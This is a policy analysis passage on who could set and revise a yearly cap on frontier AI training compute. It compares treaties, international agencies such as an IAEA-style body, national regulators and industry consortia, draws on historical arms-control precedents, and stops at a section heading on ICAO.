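# Institutions that could set and revise a frontier AI compute growth allowance

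## What is being decided when someone sets a compute growth allowance

A compute growth allowance is a legal or agreed limit on how much more computation the largest artificial intelligence (AI) training runs may use each year. Under one version, the largest run permitted next year would be 1.6 times the largest permitted this year. The allowance is one of the proposals for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. Computation appeals to proponents of pacing because outsiders can count it more easily than ideas or talent. Someone has to choose the growth rate, and someone has to be able to change it if it turns out to be wrong.

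### Training compute and the frontier

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer runs to train a model, a process that uses a body of data to adjust the numbers inside the model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of such operations a machine can perform each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

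The frontier is the largest scale of training in use at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or state body that trains models at or near that scale. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, listed the training of xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. About 2.6 million A100 chips running at full speed would need a week to do that much arithmetic.

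Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers have run more chips in parallel, used better chips and trained for longer because models trained with more compute have consistently performed better.

### The rule and how it compounds

In its simplest form the allowance is one line of arithmetic:

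C(t) = C0 × g^t

C(t) is the largest training run permitted t years after the rule begins. C0 is the baseline, the starting amount of compute, and g is the growth factor. The rate-setter is whoever has authority to choose and change g.

Suppose the baseline is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4. Three values of g give very different ceilings:

| Growth factor (g) | Ceiling after 1 year (FLOP) | After 2 years | After 3 years | Multiple of baseline after 3 years |
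|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.585 | 7.9 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^27 | about 4 |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 8 |
| 4.5 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^28 | about 91 |

The allowance in the bottom row, g = 4.5, would barely limit growth, because compute has been growing about that fast without a rule. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts growth over the past decade at four to five times a year, and Epoch AI's current figure of five would give 125 times the baseline.

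The growth factor of 1.585 in the top row is 0.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or growth of about 58%. It comes from an informal 2023 proposal, modelled on the 2°C climate target, to keep the growth of training runs below that rate until 2050. Three years at this rate would allow roughly as much growth as the historical trend delivers in eleven months. Reaching the 91-fold increase in the bottom row would take almost ten years.

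Whether g = 1.585 is slow depends on the comparison. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If that continued, g = 1.585 would let spending on the largest run rise by about 6% a year, whereas training costs now rise 3.5-fold. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so any g below about 2.5 would steadily shrink the largest permitted run relative to the chips available. Writers on pacing call this gap an overhang, and they worry that a developer who broke the rule, or who was ready on the day it ended, could jump a long way ahead at once. A rate-setter who picks a low g is assuming that inspectors can stop developers from using the overhang.

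### The other decisions

Setting a compute growth allowance involves several choices, and some of them can matter as much as the growth factor, which gets most of the attention.

One decision is where to set the baseline. The 2023 proposal set the limit at 10^24 FLOP for 2022 and raised it by 0.2 orders of magnitude each year. OpenAI's GPT-4 already exceeded this limit, which would not have reached GPT-4's level until 2029. Although the proposal allowed 58% annual growth, in practice it would have banned anything larger than GPT-4 for several years. Every developer without a model of that size also had an obvious reason to object, since they would all have had to agree to stay behind OpenAI until 2029. A baseline at the existing frontier avoids this problem, but it rewards whoever rushes through a very large run just before the rule begins. At g = 1.585, doubling the baseline raises the limit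 as much as eighteen months of permitted growth.

Fixing a baseline also means deciding what to count. When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method for measuring training compute, and they did not think the details were critical because compute was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a rule that only needs to identify roughly which models are large, but the details matter under a binding ceiling. At g = 1.585, a developer whose compute is undercounted by a sixth gains about five months of extra growth.

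The biggest question of this kind is whether to count post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after the main run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because it usually took around 1% of the main run's compute, while the European Union's AI Act leans towards counting everything that improves the model before release. Heim and Koessler's advice predates the first reasoning models of September 2024, which depend heavily on post-training. They also report that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If an allowance covered only the main run, developers would have a strong incentive to shift their growth into post-training.

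Setting an allowance also means deciding which developers it covers. A law could cover every developer that trains above a fixed amount of compute, but that group would grow as the field scaled up. Kumar and Manning projected in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A law could instead cover models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast for that group was a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which inspectors could manage much more easily.

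The formula caps the size of a single training run but not the number of developers who may make one. If every developer had the same ceiling, firms behind the leader could keep growing at the old pace until they reached it, and many firms would end up at the frontier. The alternative is to cap the total compute for all frontier training and divide it among developers, which turns the allowance into a system of quotas. It is hard to predict how many developers would claim a share. Kumar and Manning note that if the year's largest run uses half of all training compute, at most two developers can work at that scale, whereas if it uses 5%, as many as twenty can.

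Exemptions are tempting because compute is a crude measure of danger. Some models that use a lot of compute pose little risk, and a few small models may be very risky. A rate-setter might want to exempt a large scientific model with a narrow purpose, or a run devoted to safety research. Governments will probably want exemptions for their own military projects. Each exemption gives developers a reason to describe their work so that it qualifies.

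The last two choices are the review date and the default figure. The review date sets how long a figure stands before the rate-setter must reconsider it. The default figure is the growth factor, g, that applies if the rate-setter fails to decide, and it matters because it affects who benefits from deadlock. If the old g continues, deadlock favours those who preferred it. If the default is g = 1, which freezes the ceiling, people who want AI development to stop need only block agreement. If the rule lapses, the developers who most dislike it can end it by blocking agreement.

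### Setting, inspecting and enforcing

The term "AI regulator" often covers three jobs that could go to different bodies. Setting the rate means choosing g, which requires judging how much risk to accept for how much benefit. Inspecting means finding out how much compute developers used. Enforcing means acting against developers who used too much, for instance by fining them or cutting off their supply of chips.

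Inspection can be cleanly separated from the other tasks, as a plan for something other than a growth allowance shows. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies log all the work running on their chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. The auditor would need access and technical skill, but not a view about how fast AI ought to advance. Heim and Koessler write that compute providers, the firms that rent out the machines, could help outsiders verify a developer's usage without exposing its trade secrets.

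A government might trust a foreign inspector to count FLOP but not to choose the allowed growth rate, g. Much of the disagreement over institutions concerns only the body that sets this rate.

### Where the allowance sits among pacing proposals

Many proposals from 2026 are called "pacing", but most of them limit something other than the growth of training runs. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts them into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development. Safety gates require developers to meet a safety standard before they go further. Speed limits cap how much progress is allowed in a given period.

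A compute growth allowance is an input limit rather than a speed limit, because its yearly number restricts compute, and progress can be faster than compute growth. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of training, so capability could rise by much more than 58% in a year when g is 1.585. Leicht grants that input limits are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks they also look fairly easy to game, and recommends combining all three types of limit in sequence.

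Larsen and Dean's plan also limits an input, but it caps the share of a company's compute that goes to research and development on more capable AI, at 15% for example. They roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors. A company that doubled its chips could still double its research compute and remain within the cap, so the cap is more like a one-time cut than a continuing limit on growth. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) similarly credit the cap with an immediate slowdown and look for longer-term benefits from a deployment lag, under which developers may use only models some months old for AI research. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wants in law, as Parekh (2026) describes it in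 *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, also sets no figure for compute growth.

### What the frontier employees asked for

An open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", did much to popularize the word "pacing". Its signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

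The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They did not specify a growth factor, what quantity to limit, or who would set the rate. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, regards this restraint as a strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are or when to act. But we can infer very little from a signature about which g the signatory would choose. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a signatory who works at OpenAI, as saying that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Someone with that view and someone who wants g = 1.585 next January could both have signed in good conscience.

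As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have enacted a compute growth allowance. In July the letter's signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace the frontier, and in November Leicht wrote that no one knew what pacing meant in practice. The closest legal equivalent is the compute threshold, which imposes duties on developers who cross it but does not limit how large a model they may train. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

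### Four candidates and five tests

The office of rate-setter is therefore vacant, and there are four main candidates for it.

- **A treaty.** Governments could write the growth factor into an agreement among themselves and change it by agreeing again.
- **An international agency.** States could create a body to inspect training runs and perhaps also to choose g, an idea with some ancestry in OpenAI's 2023 suggestion of an annual limit on the growth of frontier capability.
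- **National regulators.** Each country could set a figure for the developers under its own jurisdiction, alone or in a network with others, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that domestic pacing give way to international pacing as early as is feasible.
- **An industry consortium.** The developers could settle on a figure themselves, much as a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urges them to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify.

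Five tests help in judging a rate-setter. Speed is how quickly it can change g once the evidence changes. The standard is demanding because two years of unrestrained growth on the current trend multiplies the largest run by about 25. Knowledge is whether the rate-setter can find out enough about models and compute to choose a sensible figure when a few companies hold most of the relevant facts. Independence is whether it can choose a figure that developers dislike. Without independence, it is open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates rather than the public. Reach is the share of the world's frontier training that the figure actually binds. Legitimacy is whether the people who must live with the figure have good reason to accept the rate-setter's right to choose it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another signatory of the July letter, thinks democratic processes,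 not individual labs, should decide the pace of progress.

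## The case for a number agreed by treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that only states can make promises that cover everyone within their borders, including their militaries. An American regulator can give orders to OpenAI and a Chinese ministry can give orders to DeepSeek, but neither can bind the other's government, and either government may want to train a frontier model of its own. For the same growth factor to hold in the United States and China, the two governments have to promise it to each other.

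Supporters also argue that a limit that leaves out a major power mostly moves frontier development elsewhere. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but everyone else carried on, they estimate that the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

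A growth allowance is gentler than a pause, but it would not buy one country much more time. Suppose the United States adopts g = 1.585 by itself, while a Chinese developer six months behind keeps growing its training runs fivefold a year. The Chinese developer draws level in a little over eight months. (This assumes that it can get the chips, which US export controls aim to prevent.)

The last argument for a treaty is that a government has to announce its withdrawal from one it has ratified. A company can quickly rewrite a voluntary pledge, and an agency can relax a rule in a technical notice that few people read. The template treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require a departing state to give six months' notice and name the extraordinary events behind its decision. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months' notice, during which the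 state would also have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

This shows that a treaty is hard to abandon quietly, but a country can still leave one openly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty for an unlimited duration, and the United States left in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance.

### What the drafts would limit

None of the three best-known plans for an international agreement contains a compute growth allowance. Two set fixed ceilings. The third, *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a deal called Plan A, which has no compute ceiling for training runs.

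| Plan | What it limits | Figure | States needed | Who may change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Training compute of any AI system | 10^24 FLOP | Any two, to enter into force | A yearly conference reviews it and a future agency would adjust it; no voting rule |
| Scher and colleagues | Training compute, and research into better methods | 10^24 FLOP | United States and China, then as many others as possible | A technical body proposes; the United States and China can each veto |
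| AI Futures Project | All new training for a time, then practices that states agree to ban | None | United States and China, then the rest of the world | No set organ or vote; governments bargain |

Miotti drafted the treaty with Akash Wasil. It would ban developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes, and require states to regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. The ceiling is far below current practice. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute. Miotti expects the ceiling to fall over time, because better algorithms will let developers build dangerous systems with less compute.

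The draft is much vaguer about who would lower the figure. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, but the text has no rule for what happens when they disagree. It leaves adjustments to an international agency, and the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create one. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper by Miotti and Wasil, names this agency MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, and gives it the power to set and update the ceiling. Until such an agency exists, any party could keep the old figure by declining the new one, because the default in treaty law is that an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

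The treaty's global compute cap could also take effect without restraining any frontier developer. Any two states, such as Iceland and Fiji, could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it.

Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by building their agreement around the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, because by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and nobody can recall the ones whose weights are public.

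Their draft also includes a procedure for changing the figure. A Coalition Technical Body tests new models and proposes changes. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, decides by consensus, so either can veto a proposal. If waiting would endanger security, the technical body's Director-General can change the figure immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because an agreement that few governments control is quicker to modify, but this means every other country has to accept a number chosen by the United States and China.

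The numbers rest on judgement, and Scher and colleagues call theirs a best guess. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Bilge that would move all development above 10^23 FLOP into a joint international laboratory. It also describes a plan by Cass-Beggs and others that sets its threshold at a "tolerable" level of risk and gives no FLOP figure. A tenfold difference between drafts is large for a rule about growth, because it equals five years of growth at g = 1.585.

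In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and the world temporarily stops all new training runs. Training later resumes under what AI Futures Project calls total research transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. A government that dislikes what it sees can ask the others to agree to a ban.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A's deal pauses software progress from about 2030 while total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033. That is roughly 4.6 times a year, close to the rate at which the largest training runs grow today without any rule. Because Plan A restricts software progress and lets compute accumulate, it is nearly the reverse of a compute growth allowance, and it would be a mistake to cite it as one. Forethought objects that the accumulated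 chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal collapsed. AI Futures Project would address this by placing each country's new data centres where its rival could most easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that the owner would destroy the chips before losing them.

Plan A also leaves open how governments would settle a disagreement. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees. An essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), objects that governments sign agreements to replace this sort of contest with a procedure, and that neither country would expose its economy to the other without knowing the procedure. A member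 of the Plan A team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and had chosen little, and that even a "relatively structureless" deal would be a significant improvement on the present.

That reply may be fair for a scenario whose main purpose is to let governments see each other's research, but it would not be enough for a growth allowance. If a treaty sets the allowance but has no way to change it, g stays at the value the negotiators first chose.

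### From a ceiling to a yearly growth factor

Negotiators could adapt either of the two ceilings. The simplest change is to replace the fixed 10^24 FLOP with C0 × g^t, so that the limit rises every year without a vote, but they would also have to raise the baseline, C0. If C0 stayed at 10^24 FLOP and the limit grew at g = 1.585, developers would have to wait about thirteen and a half years to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's.

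They would also have to either drop some prohibitions or set a date or test at which the allowance stops growing. Miotti's draft bans human-level AI and Scher and colleagues' draft bans superintelligence, whatever amount of compute a developer uses. If large enough runs can produce such systems, an allowance that grows forever will eventually permit those runs.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continues, developers will be able to do three times as much each year under a fixed compute ceiling. To hold capability steady through compute limits alone, the allowance would have to shrink to about a third of its previous level each year. If it instead grew by a factor of g = 1.585 a year, effective compute would grow about 4.8-fold a year. Scher and colleagues therefore propose banning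 research on better training methods, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

Adding a growth factor to Scher and colleagues' draft would also reverse the effect of the veto. Under the draft, the ceiling stays where it is when the two governments cannot agree, which favours caution. With a growth factor, the ceiling would keep rising without agreement, to the advantage of whichever government wanted fast growth.

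A ceiling at today's frontier would be easier to enforce than a much lower one, and supporters of an allowance could make more of this. To enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because 16 of them could reach the ceiling in about two years. They expect the smaller clusters to be difficult to find. If the ceiling were at today's frontier, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the equivalent cluster would have about 8,000 chips. They think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000. Inspectors would therefore be looking for clusters roughly as large as those that can probably be found already, though a cheat might still try to link several smaller sites.

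A deal like Plan A could allow chip inspection to go further. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the United States and China each sending auditors to the other's licensed data centres and chip factories, using monitoring technology that would take one or two years to get ready. The United States would then be confident about at least 98.5% of China's chips.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

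We have some evidence about what happens when rival powers write numbers into a treaty. On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five powers agreed to build none for ten years.

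As Scher and colleagues note, the treaty limits required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, which is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to set a limit below what states already have. The United States and Japan also abandoned large building programmes. The powers relied on declared inventories and notice of replacements instead of international inspectors, which was feasible because battleships are hard to hide.

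Navies shifted to building the types of ship that the treaty restricted less. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. All five navies were soon building cruisers at or near the maximum size, and some exceeded it. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to fix this. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept them.

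The cruiser clause left the same gap as the simplest compute growth allowance, which limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. It took eight years to close the gap for cruisers, and then only for three of the five powers.

The treaty also limited total aircraft carrier tonnage, but generously, and it let navies convert some of the capital ships they would otherwise have scrapped into carriers. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The negotiators had set their strictest limits on battleships, which they thought were decisive in 1922, but twenty years later carriers mattered more. A rate-setter who counts only training compute could likewise miss something that becomes more important.

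The treaty ended because Japan stopped accepting its assigned ratio. Many Japanese naval officers had wanted 70% of American strength and resented the 60% they got. Their faction gained influence in the early 1930s, as Japan expanded into Manchuria. In 1934 Japan demanded a common upper limit for all the major fleets. The United States and Britain refused, and that December Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

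Supporters can take some comfort from the fact that Japan left openly and its rivals had two years to prepare. A growth allowance might also cause less resentment than the naval ratio did, because a single ceiling on the largest run ranks no country below another. But a common limit shifts the difficulty to the country in front, this time the United States, because it lets the country behind catch up. A treaty that instead divided up total compute would have to assign shares, which would bring back the quarrel over ratios.

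### The diplomatic record in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. US President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Trump acknowledged the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He was not asked about a growth factor, but his reason for rejecting a slowdown would count against any rule that let China catch up.

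*The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Xi used that weekend's BRICS summit of emerging economies in New Delhi to propose a China-led network that would share open-source AI with developing countries. This plan to spread AI fits poorly with a cap on training, because a limit on future runs cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. Hsiao also reports that the executive who proposed pacing concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

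AI Futures Project expects that China would want a treaty, because a country that is falling behind has the most to fear from a race. The critical essay on Plan A doubts this. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months, lists many industries in which China is ahead, and questions whether Chinese leaders would accept one of the most invasive deals in history to escape a defeat they do not expect. The Plan A team replied that if China does catch up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. Both points seem right, which is discouraging because together they would mean that each government is most likely to want a treaty when the other is least likely to.

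Other governments have been more willing to talk. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year. The same month, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither the United States nor China joined. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. As announced, none of these initiatives includes a figure for compute.

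A hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents would commit the two governments to much less than a growth factor would. Miotti's treaty provides for an international hotline between leaders, and Scher and colleagues list American and Chinese hotlines among the steps governments could take today. A hotline would not restrain either country, but officials who have never discussed an AI accident with each other are unlikely to agree on a growth factor.

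### Whether agreement would come too late

The obvious objection is that treaties are slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START I nuclear treaty in 1991. The Washington naval conference finished in under three months, but its treaty took another eighteen months to enter into force. On the current trend, the largest training run grows about elevenfold in eighteen months. Even the optimists at AI Futures Project put their deal in 2029.

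Supporters of domestic rules reply that these can come first and that governments can coordinate them later. AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation, but within a month the group had shifted its emphasis, writing in August 2026 that it may be good to begin at home. It argued that American limits would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. If this effect is large, the claim that a one-country limit merely moves frontier development elsewhere is too pessimistic, but if it is small, the United States would be losing its lead while it waited for a partner.

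Larsen and Dean place their domestic proposal in the same sequence. They think capping the share of compute spent on research would gain a year, which would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use that year to put Plan A or MIRI's agreement in place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also lists coordination among companies in democratic countries before coordination with authoritarian governments, but adds that the steps need not come strictly in order.

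In Scher and colleagues' illustration of how the joining up might happen, the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and some tracking of chips. They then make annual confidential disclosures about their most consequential systems and warn each other before very large training runs. They don't negotiate limits or test ways of verifying them until after that. A government could run a domestic allowance throughout these early stages, and the warnings about large runs would give each side some idea of whether the other's allowance was real.

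This is a reasonable answer to the charge of slowness, but it concedes a lot, because someone other than the parties to a treaty would set the rate for the first few years, and perhaps for many. Supporters of a treaty would then be arguing only for how the number should eventually be set, and would still need a view about who should choose it next year.

It is also risky for governments to put off agreeing on how to count operations. Miotti counts 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. If two countries counted differently, their laws could have the same baseline and the same g but permit runs of different sizes, and they could discover this only when they tried to combine the laws.

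## The case for an international agency, with power to inspect or also to set the number

Governments can write a growth factor g into a treaty, but they have to renegotiate whenever they want to change it. An international agency would have permanent staff who could count compute all year, and it might also have a board that could change g without a summit. Most proposals would have the agency count compute but are vague about whether it could also change g.

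### OpenAI's proposal and later designs

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the leading developers might coordinate either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Separately, the three thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, for AI efforts above some threshold of capability or compute. This authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

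The yearly limit in the post applies to capability, so it is not a compute growth allowance. The post uses compute only to decide whom to inspect. It is also unclear about who would choose the rate. "We could collectively agree" suggests that the developers would, in which case the new agency would enforce a rate chosen by an industry consortium.

OpenAI's later statements still call for an international organization but leave out the yearly growth rate. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) calls for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. A month later Altman proposed a US-led forum to set standards and analyse risks, according to *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September OpenAI was asking for shared safety bars that would determine when development should slow or stop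 (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Someone would still have to decide how much growth to allow when those bars don't require a slowdown or stop.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards for frontier developers, inspect companies and data centres, and help countries share in the benefits of AI. It would not set a growth figure. Enforcement would come from a companion deal, the Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that did not comply. This is a serious threat because many steps in making those chips each depend on only one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries.

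Belfield's agency would pose two problems for a growth allowance. Belfield expects that China would probably not join, which would leave the closest foreign competitors to American developers free to grow. The agency would also have a duty to both promote and police AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. The duty to promote AI would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join, but it would also put the agency's board under pressure to spread AI widely while limiting its growth.

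*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agency that would certify countries instead of inspecting firms. This International AI Organization would check that each country's laws met a common standard and that its regulators could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. Certified countries would refuse to buy products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. The paper suggests making these trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a violator would then be the default, and a government would have to make a political effort to avoid it.

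Trager and colleagues sketch standards that include a licence for models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, a threshold that would need adjusting as algorithms improved. A licence threshold does not cap growth, but the design could include a growth allowance. Each country would have to hold its developers' largest run to C0 × g^t, and a country that let them grow faster would lose access to chips and customers. These penalties would be weakest against the United States, which designs most of the chips and buys much of the AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left, others could follow. They also leave out military AI, so an army could train a model above the ceiling without breaking any rule.

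All these designs depend on outsiders being able to count compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief that gives the views of independent scientists rather than the UN's, explains why they might be able to. Frontier training needs large, visible data centres, few companies have them, and one manufacturer makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Under one scheme in the brief, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the company renting out the machines would check the notice before giving the developer access. Checking before the run suits a growth allowance because a fine imposed afterwards does not remove the model.

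The Board's scientists think that auditors could verify amounts of compute now or soon if the developer cooperates. Rival governments would also want chips that report on their own use and resist tampering by a state. Every version of the agency depends on this kind of verification, but expert estimates of what it would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

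### One annual decision under three mandates

Suppose g is 1.585 and in March researchers discover a training method that needs half as many operations for the same result. The agency's staff think g should fall to 1.2 next year.

An agency that can only inspect reports its measurements to governments, which decide what to do about g. Until they agree on a change, inspectors continue to approve runs up to the existing ceiling, which rises by 58% in January.

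With an advisory mandate, the agency publishes 1.2 as its recommendation, and each government must reply by a fixed date. A government can still keep 1.585, but it must publicly give its reasons for preferring a higher figure.

With a rule-setting mandate, the agency's members or board vote on a proposed allowance of 1.2. If enough vote in favour, it becomes the ceiling for everyone in January, including the states that voted against it. Governments usually keep an escape clause when they give an international body this kind of power, and states' use of these clauses has shaped much of the history of such bodies.

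### Inspection and advice at the IAEA

The IAEA, which began work in 1957, has versions of the first two mandates. Under safeguards agreements with states, its inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and its board can report violations to the UN Security Council. Its statute also lets it write safety standards, which are binding on its own operations and the projects it assists. Countries can mostly choose whether to adopt them elsewhere.

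The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no general power to decide how much uranium a country may enrich. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran and six other governments limited Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, and the IAEA measured the stockpile. In July 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal, inspectors confirmed that Iran had exceeded the limit. The inspectors did their job well, but they could not change the limit or save the agreement.

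Supporters of an inspection mandate can point out that 178 of the 193 UN members have joined the IAEA, by Belfield's count. But the agency took thirteen years to get its model agreement on inspections, and what inspectors may do still depends on what each state has signed. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reports that the planned US-Saudi nuclear deal leaves out the Additional Protocol, the agency's strongest standard set of inspection powers. Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at sites that Saudi Arabia had declared, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. A government that wanted to cheat on a compute ceiling would presumably use a data centre it had not declared.

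A state can also refuse to admit inspectors. Iran has not let them into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA has since been unable to verify Iran's stock of near weapons-grade uranium (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Iran says it cannot discuss inspections under threat of attack, and it has told the agency to keep what it learns confidential. Governments that regard data centres as military assets would have similar worries about telling an inspector the centres' locations and sizes.

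Critics of the analogy often object that AI is software, which spreads much more easily than uranium. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely for this reason, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Belfield replies that a frontier training run is hard to hide, even though a finished model is easy to copy. If the trend continues, the largest run in 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of power. This reply defends a growth allowance well, because the allowance restrains only the largest runs.

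A more serious problem is that the IAEA mainly inspects countries other than the United States and China, where inspectors for a growth allowance would spend most of their time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspection compulsory for states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept some inspections voluntarily. Those five all want to stop other countries getting nuclear weapons, and Trager and colleagues observe that this shared interest made the IAEA easier to govern. The IAEA's long membership list is therefore weak evidence that the United States and China would accept inspectors under a growth allowance.

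### Rules with exceptions at ICAO

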